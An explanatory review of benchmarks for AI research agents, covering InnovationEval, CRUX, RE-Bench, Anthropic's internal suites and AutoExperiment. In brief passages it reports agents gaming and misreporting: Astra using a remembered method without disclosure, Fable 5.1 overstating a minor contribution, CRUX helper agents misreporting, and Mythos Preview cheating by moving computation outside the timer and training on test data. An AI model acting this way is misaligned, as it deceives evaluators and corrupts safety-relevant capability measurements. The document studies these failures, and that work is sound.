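| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO and dropped it; also below SDPO |
| Fable 5 | Paper supplied | Still below SDPO |

Astra got its score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not report this, but it searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" while working. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative results, and then presented a different change as its main contribution, although that change added little to the score.

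A ranking based on this table would put Astra above Sol, but that would not mean Astra is better at inventing methods, because Astra could work from a technique it remembered while Sol had to find one. Whether a task is unseen depends on the model, so this one stopped measuring discovery for the newest models within nine months of the SDPO paper's appearance, even though the task itself had not changed.

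The runs with prior knowledge still help separate having an idea from carrying it out. Fable 5's two attempts make the cleanest comparison because only the supplied paper differed. If the missing idea had been the only obstacle, Fable 5 should have reached SDPO's level with the paper. It did not, so Owen and Bye infer that execution is also a bottleneck.

That makes Sol's 15% harder to interpret. An agent with an excellent idea and poor execution can get the same score as an agent with no idea. After a few bad results, Fable 5.1 rejected a method that is known to work. If it had invented the method itself, the evaluators might never have learned that the rejected idea was good.

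*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separates the two abilities by having the tested model design experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent implements the experiments. A model gets a multiplier of two if it matches the best human expert's score on each task using half as much experimental computation. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, so it needed less than half the computation the experts had used.

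This suggests that a strong model can choose experiments well when another agent does the coding. It doesn't contradict InnovationEval, since Opus 5.5 is newer than Sol and Fable 5 and the tasks are different. TasteVal also fixes the research problem and has a score to aim for. FIRE-Bench instead withholds the experimental design behind published findings.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

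Many research questions have no single score by which to judge an answer. For these, CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, realistic tasks, uses what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, carries out its own study and writes its own paper. The original authors, who know the question best, then grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

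Researchers more commonly judge AI-written papers by submitting them for ordinary peer review. Three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 were submitted to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes.

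CRUX used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper examines whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The TabPFN paper concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differs from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed harmlessly. It had to do this without knowing the correct answers for the new data.

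The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they helped set the budgets. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 for model use, additional credit for graphics processors, and full web access. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a second copy of the model, which saw only the paper and a review form. The researchers extended the five-day deadline by one day, fixed a software bug, and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research.

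The authors of the original papers rejected both results:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and produced code that reproduced every result. Before the runs, nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but neither did. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. They found a few minor results interesting, such as the finding that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harm, did not make it misbehave more widely.

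### How the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures in the logs: poor judgement about what makes publishable research, uncreative responses to flaws in a study's design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions.

These failures reinforced each other. The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and comparing three methods, but after five hours it had tried only one, seen some positive results and settled on it. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using tests too small to justify the decision. It then stopped looking for an alarm and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He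 agreed from experience that the particular signals the agent tried don't work, so the error was generalizing from a few failures.

The AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, even though the criticism called for a better experiment or a new approach. It is unclear how good these AI reviews were, since both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

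The agents still had time and money when they stopped. Each had used well under half of its model budget, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu and colleagues found similar impatience and poor resource management in agents built on older models, including GPT-5. Both CRUX papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

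Unlike Epoch AI, the CRUX researchers found no significant attempt to inflate results. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught its helpers inventing or misreporting something in five cases. The difference may come from the tasks, since rerunning a training job is an easy way to raise a number and the CRUX studies had no number to raise. The models and instructions also differed, so this is only a guess.

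To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the original agent had relied mainly on artificial shifts. Otherwise, it failed in much the same ways, running underpowered experiments and making no new contribution.

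The repeat makes it unlikely that one faulty scaffold explains the whole result. A better scaffold might still have changed it, and the researchers spent less time preparing Codex than OpenClaw. Before the study, they surveyed twelve collaborators. Eight said a stronger scaffold might fix a failure, and three said it would.

### How far to trust the grades

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The Personas reviewer wrote in a side comment that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper", but a paper could answer the question well without making the same point. The CRUX core team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and one of its members is an author of the TabPFN paper.

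This kind of bias could easily turn a borderline acceptance into a borderline rejection. It is less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2, especially when the AI reviewers found many of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues have published the expert reviews so that others can check them.

The study has no human comparison. The original authors spent months on their papers, while the agents had six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each agent had to answer only one question from the original paper and left much of its budget unused, so more time would have produced a longer paper with the same flaws. That prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't show what a good researcher would have achieved in the same six days. The scores would be much easier to interpret if the reviewers had also graded a paper that a person wrote under those conditions, without knowing whether a person or an agent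 wrote each paper.

### What one or two projects can support

A single failure is enough to refute the claim that agents can carry out any AI research project by themselves. It says very little about how often they would succeed. An agent with success rate p fails n independent projects in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability at 5% gives the highest success rate that remains plausible after n failures:

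highest plausible p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Projects failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

After two failures out of two, then, an agent might still succeed on most projects. Running TabPFN again with another agent doesn't change this much, because it is still the same project. The formula also assumes a random sample, but CRUX needed authors willing to share unpublished work, and it deliberately chose open-ended questions. The agents might do better on projects that require less creativity.

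Claude Fable's results show how much an evaluator's opinion of a model can depend on the choice of project. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 failed to beat the baseline, while Sol made a small gain. In the contest to train an image classifier, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* credits Fable with new ideas that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not match. Those two models' gains came mostly from shortening training.

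Studying a project in depth can explain its result. A score alone would not show that Sol had borrowed its method, that Fable 5.1 had given up on a technique that works, or that the Personas agent had stopped exploring after five hours. These observations suggest specific things to test on more tasks. For example, an evaluator could give agents a method that is known to work but gives poor results at first, and measure how often they abandon it.

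However, interpreting logs takes judgement. The CRUX researchers could not agree on whether their agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early belief. Two projects are too few to settle the question, because both explanations predict much the same behaviour in each.

### The price of more projects

More projects would narrow the uncertainty, but each one takes a lot of labour. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, say that the CRUX team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs. At that rate, at least 50 hours per paper, thirty papers would take at least 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person. The original authors would also need days for each review.

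Computing is also expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, InnovationEval's allowance of 3,000 hours costs $6,000. Testing one agent on thirty projects of that size, with three attempts at each, would cost $540,000. OpenRSI, a research community that is preparing a benchmark based on real model-development projects, lists larger sample tasks, which need between 5,815 and 20,864 GPU-hours per run on H100s, a powerful type of GPU. At the same price, one attempt at the largest would cost about $42,000.

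TasteVal is a compromise between depth and breadth. It has eight tasks and allows at most 40 H100-hours per run, so one attempt at all eight uses at most 320 H100-hours, about a ninth of what InnovationEval allows for one project. The human comparison was large, with 24 experts and at least two on every task, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier still runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The model may be only slightly more efficient than the experts or more than four times as efficient.

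An evaluator would also have to keep replacing the projects. The Personas paper is now public, so future models may train on it. Sherburn keeps the TasteVal tasks private to make them last longer, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair. CRUX published its evidence so readers can examine it, but developers can now train their next models on both research questions and an expert's account of what was wrong with each answer.

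## RE-Bench: the same research tasks at different time budgets

RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on the same research tasks at several time budgets. Its tasks are shorter than those in InnovationEval and the CRUX studies, which each gave an agent one long deadline and didn't measure what people could do under the same limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench in November 2024. It consists of seven research engineering environments, each with starting code, a goal and a scoring program. Wijk and colleagues (2024) built the environments by hand and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts, about ten per environment.

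| Environment | What the agent or expert has to do |
|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast code for a calculation on a graphics processor |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it does |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose word representations are scrambled |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a language model without using division or exponentials |
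| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a large training run from small ones |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a chatbot |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write a scaffold that helps a weaker model solve programming problems |

The experts worked in the same environments as the agents and were scored the same way. They improved on the starting code in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The tasks were therefore neither too hard nor too easy for a skilled person with one working day.

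### From raw results to a common scale

One environment measures seconds and another measures the share of problems solved, so Wijk and colleagues put every result on a common scale where the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. The share of SDPO's gain in InnovationEval is scaled the same way.

Suppose a script takes 240 seconds at the start and 60 seconds in the reference version, and an agent gets it down to 120. RE-Bench uses the logarithm of running times, so each halving of the time counts as equal progress. The agent has made one of the two halvings between the start and the reference, so its score is log(240/120) / log(240/60), or 0.5. Using the raw times would give (240 − 120) / (240 − 60), or 0.67. The score isn't capped at the reference, so a script that ran in 30 seconds would score 1.5.

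### The winner depends on the budget

Wijk and colleagues compared the experts with agents built on the leading models of 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview:

| Total time per environment | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high as the best agents |

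An evaluator who had tested only at two hours would have reported that AI was far ahead of human experts at research engineering, but testing only at 32 hours would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion.

The ratio at two hours makes the gap between agents and people look larger than it is. People need time to read unfamiliar code, and early scores are low, so a small difference in score can produce a large ratio. An agent at 0.2 has four times the score of a person at 0.05, but both are still much closer to the starting solution than to the reference.

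The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and at much lower cost, so they could also get more done in the same number of hours. This speed helps most when each test takes seconds, as with a kernel, and less when every test requires training a model, because agents and experts then have to wait for the same hardware. An agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did, which an average over seven environments would hide.

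### Sixteen short attempts or one long one

The experts' 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts, and the agents' score is the best of a larger number of shorter attempts. Nobody in the study worked on a task for 32 hours, so the comparison is between two ways of using best-of-k scoring and doesn't measure how experts or agents would handle a four-day project.

A year later, Google used a similar set-up for its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), splitting a 32-hour budget into 16 two-hour attempts. It ran 24 attempts per task, repeatedly drew random samples of 16 from them, and took the highest score in each sample. If it drew with replacement, as is usual for this method, each attempt appears in about half of the samples, so a single exceptional attempt can raise the estimate a lot.

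Restarting has diminishing returns. Suppose an agent's two-hour scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The expected best score then rises like this:

| Two-hour attempts | Total hours | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 128 | 0.77 |

Each fourfold increase in time adds less than the one before, even though the agent never gets tired or stuck. Real agents probably gain less than this, because attempts by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes. The experts' four attempts came mostly from different people with different ideas, so taking the best of four should help them more than it helps an agent.

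A long attempt lets the agent build on what it has learned. If a solution needs five hours of groundwork, no number of two-hour attempts will produce it. But in a long attempt the agent can also choose a wrong approach early and stick with it, as the Personas agent did when it settled on one method after five hours. Short attempts suit tasks where the main difficulty is finding one good idea, and long ones suit tasks where later work builds on earlier work. A report of a 32-hour budget is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the length of each attempt.

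In the Scaling Law Experiment the agent never sees its score and can't pick out its best attempt, so Google averaged all the runs instead of taking the highest. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on this task and on Optimize LLM Foundry. The Scaling Law Experiment result is an improvement in the average run, while the Optimize LLM Foundry result is an improvement in the best of 16 runs. On the other three tasks that Google ran, the new model did about as well as the old ones. Google left out two environments because they need internet access.

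### What a time budget measures

Shortening the time budget makes a task harder while leaving the problem, data and scoring unchanged. Few other changes an evaluator can make do this. Deleting code or adding hints, for example, changes what the agent reads. Comparing scores at several budgets shows how much an agent gains from more time. This matters for forecasting because an agent that stops improving after two hours can't replace a researcher on a month-long project, even if it does well in those two hours.

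For the same reason, varying the time budget can't test familiarity. The budget doesn't change whether an agent has seen a kernel trick in its training data. Familiarity might produce the 2024 pattern, since an agent that recalls standard methods would improve quickly at first and then run out of things to recall. An agent that works fast but reasons poorly about its own results would show the same early lead and levelling off. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running new versions of the tasks at the same budgets.

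Another approach is to measure how long people take to reach a given level of performance. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants worked with a randomly assigned Claude model, either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, the same kind of task as Optimize LLM Foundry. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The 3.6 hours saved are easier to interpret than a difference in scores, because hours, unlike points, mean the same thing on any task. But the study was a pilot on a single task, and its results can't be compared with the 2024 agents' scores because it measured people working with AI.

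### Where newer models stand

The human lead of 2024 is history. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives the share of runs that passed, taken from METR's public logs:

| Model | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These figures count each run as a pass or a fail, which discards the partial progress that RE-Bench was designed to record. The 2024 models score very low by this measure, although agents built on them outscored the experts when both had two hours. GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25% of its runs, a lower share than the older GPT-5, so progress is less steady than the table suggests. But a 97% pass rate clearly shows that the test is saturated at this pass mark.

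Wijk and colleagues released the environments and the agents' logs publicly, so some of the rise may come from later models having seen them in training. The pass rates can't show how much of the rise this explains.

METR also uses RE-Bench in a larger suite, where time refers to how long a skilled person needs to finish a task and serves as the measure of its difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, explained that the aim was a single measure that could track progress for longer than any one benchmark could.

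Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that suite is also nearly saturated and that it is now very hard to tell strong models apart. She puts the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times are uncertain too. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

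### How far seven tasks can stand for AI research

All seven environments supply a problem, working code and a score to improve. They test the engineering that Owen's interviewees found slow, but barely test the ability to choose what to study. Each task also takes no more than a day. Even a perfect score would not show whether an agent could have completed either of the CRUX projects.

Google considers a model that does badly on RE-Bench unlikely to speed up AI research much, because real research demands more than these narrow tasks do. This reasoning is sensible, and it applied to Gemini 3 Pro, which was still well below Google's alert level in November 2025. But a 97% pass rate doesn't show whether a model can do the rest of the job.

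With only seven environments, each one also has a large effect on the average. If an agent's score on one environment rises from 0 to 1, its average rises by 0.14, which someone reading only the average might mistake for a general improvement. Even a much larger suite is sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its time-horizon suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs.

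### Anthropic's easier and harder versions

Laboratories build similar suites for internal use. Anthropic needed one to show that its models could *not* yet do the work of a junior researcher, since that ability would require stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a suite of machine learning tasks, several of which come in versions of different difficulty:

| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
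|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Make the code at least 4 times faster | Make it 100 times faster |
| Time-series forecasting | Build a basic working model | Beat the best known methods |
| Scaffold for a weaker model | Beat standard scaffolds | Beat an expert's scaffold |
| Compiler for a new programming language | Pass basic tests | Pass advanced tests |

The harder versions were useful because models passed the easier ones first. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 typically passed two of the kernel versions but missed the hardest. A few months later, Sonnet 4.5 became the first Claude model to pass the hardest version, with its best run making the code 108 times faster. In the compiler tests, the gap between models was much larger at the advanced level. Sonnet 4.5 passed 81.7% of the basic tests and 29.7% of the advanced ones, while Opus 4.1 passed 75.6% and 8.3%.

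The ranking of two models can reverse as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's earlier system card, Opus 4 scored higher than Sonnet 4 on the basic compiler tests (64% to 50%) but lower on the advanced ones (9% to 17%).

The "hard" version of a task may differ from the easy one only in having a higher pass mark. Sonnet 4.5's lowest forecasting error was 5.91 on the easy version and 5.30 on the hard one, so it did better on the hard version. Most of this difference disappears when Anthropic converts the errors with the formula exp(−error/30), which gives 0.82 for the easy version and 0.84 for the hard one.

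Anthropic has a second suite, based on scaled-down versions of its researchers' own projects, with a threshold of 0.6. Opus 4 scored 0.355, below the older Sonnet 3.7 at 0.440. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly for Sonnet 3.7. The same tuning problem affects public benchmarks, but here it may have made the newer model look worse. Sonnet 4.5 later scored 0.514.

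### When the internal tasks ran out

With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic declared a few tasks in the first suite saturated and stopped using them to rule out dangerous ability. The rest followed within months. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists these results:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, best speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× |
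| Language model training, average speed-up | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Compiler tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

According to the summary, the suite is saturated and Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task. Scores still differ between models, but the differences no longer matter for the decision. Once every model is far above the 100× threshold, a score of 399× is no better evidence than 190× that a model can't replace a researcher. Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat, which Anthropic excluded from the scores. One was to move the computation outside the timed part of the program, and the other was to find the forecasting test data and train on it.

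The scaffold matters here as much as the model does. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the Opus 4.6 system card, mentions an experimental scaffold that reached 427× with the same model that scored 190× in the table. It adds that Anthropic equates a 300× speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. By that measure, the agent did the equivalent of more than 40 hours of expert work on a task Anthropic had designed to be out of reach.

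Anthropic's tests could no longer show whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Extra hours on RE-Bench would not have exposed this weakness, because every RE-Bench task comes with its evaluation already written.

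## AutoExperiment: removing more of the code

Every RE-Bench task starts from a working program, while AutoExperiment tasks start from a program with pieces missing and get harder as more pieces are removed. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025) introduced AutoExperiment to cover the range between reproducing a published paper and replicating it. Researchers reproduce a paper by running its original code to check whether they get the published numbers, and replicate it by rewriting the code from the paper's description and running that.

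Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who study how well agents handle social science papers, use the words differently and count rewriting the code as a kind of reproduction. The distinction is still useful. An agent that can only reproduce saves people a lot of tedious work with software versions and file paths. But a researcher with a new idea has no code for it yet, so they need an agent that can replicate, because it can turn a written description of a method into an experiment.

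### How the variants are made

Kim and colleagues took four published machine learning papers whose code they had verified and identified 85 functions essential to the experiments. A function is a named block of code that does one job, such as calculating the error that a model learns to reduce. To make a variant, they blank out n functions from one paper's code. The agent receives the paper, the incomplete code and the command that runs the experiment. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment in a sandbox, and match the original results within 5%.

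The agent doesn't have to restore the original code exactly. If the original accuracy was 80% and the tolerance is 5% of that figure, any result from 76% to 84% counts as a match. An agent could leave out a detail that adds two percentage points of accuracy and still pass.

The four papers have 23, 33, 14 and 15 essential functions. The missing functions always come from the same paper, so the number of possible variants is

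C(23,n) + C(33,n) + C(14,n) + C(15,n)

where C(m,n) is again the number of ways to choose n things from m.

| Functions missing (n) | Possible variants | Share from the largest paper | Variants run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 39% | 85 |
| 2 | 977 | 54% | 94 |
| 3 | 8,046 | 68% | 98 |
| 4 | 52,141 | 78% | 100 |
| 5 | 275,990 | 86% | 100 |

This produces many variants from little material, but the large numbers are misleading. All 275,990 variants at n=5 are combinations of the same 85 functions from the same four papers. Kim and colleagues ran a random sample of at most 100 variants at each level, which at n=5 is about one in 2,760. If every variant was equally likely to be drawn, about 86 of the 100 came from a single paper and about two came from the two smallest papers combined. The n=5 score would then mostly reflect performance on one paper, whereas the n=1 score is spread across all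 four.

### From one missing function to two

Success rates fell sharply when a second function was removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 36.5% to 9.6%, GPT-4o from 35.3% to 8.5%, and GPT-4o-mini from 27.1% to 2.1%. GPT-4o-mini solved about three-quarters as many variants as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with one function missing (n=1), but less than a quarter as many with two missing (n=2). Testing only single functions would have made these two models seem much closer, although the n=2 figures are based on only nine successes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two for GPT-4o-mini.

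Some of the failures were due to chance. Kim and colleagues found that agents succeeded significantly more often with five attempts at each variant than with one. The size of such a gain depends on whether an agent fails on the same functions each time. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only the same 36.5% of functions every time, five attempts would leave its score at 36.5%. If it had a 36.5% chance on every function, five independent attempts would raise its score to about 90%. Any real gain means that the agent can write some functions that it often gets wrong, so a program that could pick out the correct attempt would be valuable. Kim and colleagues recommend work on such verifiers. They also found that agents that could run and debug their code did better than fixed procedures that could not.

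Unsurprisingly, the paper's text became more useful as more code was removed. When one function is missing, the remaining code shows a lot about it, including its name, its inputs and how later steps use its output. When five are missing, some of those clues are missing too, and the agent has to get the information from the paper. The higher levels therefore test reading as well as coding, which makes them closer to replication.

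### Are two missing functions two separate problems?

Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fall from 36.5% to 9.6% would happen even if removing the second function made the first no harder to restore. If restoring each function is a separate problem and the agent succeeds at each with probability p, it restores both with probability p². For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is 0.365 × 0.365, or about 13.3%.

The observed rate is somewhat lower than 13.3%. The same calculation for all four models gives:

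| Model | One missing | Predicted for two | Observed for two | Successes in 94 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9, against 12.5 predicted |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 8, against 11.7 predicted |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 9, against 9.5 predicted |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% | 2, against 6.9 predicted |

All four models fell short of the prediction, which suggests that removing a second function makes the first one harder to restore. One possible reason is that the second function may have shown how the program stores its data. Another is that a wrong result is harder to trace when the mistake could be in either function.

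*EXP-Bench* (Kon, 2026) reports a more extreme case of agents succeeding on parts of a task but failing the whole. Agents that had to design and run experiments scored 20% to 35% on individual aspects such as design or correct implementation, but completed only 0.5% of experiments in full. Even this result doesn't require compounding in the stronger sense, because four independent steps, each with a 27% chance of success, would also produce a success rate of about 0.5%.

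AutoExperiment provides only weak evidence of compounding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortfall is three or four successes out of 94, about one standard error, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is half a success. Only GPT-4o-mini's shortfall is close to two standard errors. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because anything unusual about the choice of functions would affect them all.

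The p² prediction is also rough because more test cases have to pass when more functions are missing. This could bring the observed rate below p² even if the two functions were unrelated.

The mix of functions also changes, because the largest paper supplies 39% of the variants at n=1 and 54% at n=2. Suppose an agent restored 50% of that paper's functions and 28% of the others. Its overall rate at n=1 would still be about 36.5%, but if its success on each function were independent, its predicted rate at n=2 would be 17%. If it instead restored 20% of the largest paper's functions and 47% of the others, the n=1 rate would be the same, but the n=2 prediction would be 12%. These splits are invented, but they show that the mix alone can move the prediction by more than the gap it is supposed to explain.

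Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect. If an agent sometimes can't get the experiment to run at all, it fails on both functions together, so the chance of restoring both is higher than p². Compounding could therefore be stronger than it appears in the table.

A cleaner test would compare the result for each pair of functions with the results for the same two functions individually. The evaluator would blank out function A alone and function B alone, several times each, then blank out both, and require the same test cases to pass in all three conditions. Removing more functions at once wouldn't help with models this weak. At a 36.5% success rate per function, a model facing five independent problems would be expected to solve all five in fewer than one in 100 variants, so the observed rate could hardly fall below the prediction.

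### Four papers with public code

AutoExperiment compares difficulty levels on the same papers, so lower scores at higher levels don't simply reflect harder papers, except to the extent that the mix of papers changes between levels. But four papers can't represent machine learning research, and Kim and colleagues chose papers with working code, which many published repositories lack.

The code was also public, so the models may have trained on it and may remember functions that were removed from the agent's folder. An agent that remembered each function imperfectly would fail more often when it had to recall several, so the lower scores at higher n don't show that the models were working from the paper.

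### Newer models and successors

The four models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that a test run once shows how the models of the time performed, and that only running it again on later models shows progress. AutoExperiment's scores are best read as a measure of models from that period. Newer tests cover different parts of the range from running code to rewriting it, but they use different papers and rules.

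Agents have little room left to improve at reproducing results from existing code. CORE-Bench gives an agent a paper's code and data, along with questions it can answer by getting the code to run. In the hardest version, the agent gets no instructions beyond the repository's README. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 39 tasks correctly in a corrected edition. They had found shortcuts in 20 of the 45 original tasks, such as results left in files the agent could read. The scaffold still made a large difference, with GPT-5.4 scoring 51% in one and 95% in another.

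*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the range. It uses 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, and the difficulty of each depends on what its authors released. Some released everything, some withheld the trained model, and some released no code.

| What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
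| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best agent on the first two tiers, scored 12% on the third. The difference between the first and third tiers is statistically clear, but the difference between the first and second is not. The tiers contain different papers, so part of the gap may come from the papers. For example, authors who release no code may also describe their methods less carefully. AutoExperiment avoids that problem by deleting code from the same papers, while RECLAIM has 25 times as many papers and includes ones that never came with code. Salunkhe and colleagues consider memorisation less likely for those papers, since their authors had published no implementation for a model to learn.

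The logs show that an error in one part can ruin a whole replication. In 63 of 400 runs, the agent wrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a component tended to test it first against some quantity in the paper. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents could have run more checks. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so the success rates are probably lower than the leading agents could have achieved.

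Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, tested leading models at the replication end of this range. Their agents received a paper with one results figure blacked out and had an hour to recreate it, using smaller experiments if necessary. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still had plenty of room to improve. Every agent also did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suspect this is partly because the training data contains less about new papers, but new papers also need more computation and are harder to scale down.

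FrontierCS 2 comes closest to testing a much larger gap in the code. For each of its 48 tasks, which come from across computer science, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) deleted a paper's entire contribution from its repository. The remaining code still declares and calls the deleted functions, and the agent may edit only the files that held them (DiscoGen also varies which parts of a program an agent may edit). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, the highest share among the 12 agents. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed.

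Here the agent often has to improve on the authors' code rather than just restore it. In a task about generating video faster, the new code must take at most 96% of the original's running time while keeping the picture quality almost the same, so a perfectly remembered copy of the authors' code would fail. The agents also have no network access, so they can't download the original. Both rules make memory less useful than in AutoExperiment, although an agent that remembers the authors' method still starts ahead of one that has to invent its own.

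A pass on FrontierCS 2 therefore requires much more than a pass on AutoExperiment, and the 58% can't be compared with the 36.5%. Each task also has only one level of deletion, so the benchmark can't measure how quickly today's agents get worse as more code is removed.

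## The NanoGPT speedrun: one research goal, nineteen steps and several levels of hint

AutoExperiment makes a task harder by deleting code, whereas the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark leaves the code complete and varies how much the agent knows about the improvement it has to make. This second benchmark takes its tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

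### The human contest

Contestants train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a fixed collection of web text using one machine with eight H100 processors. The clock stops when the model's loss on separate validation text falls to 3.28. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing between about 27 equally likely tokens.

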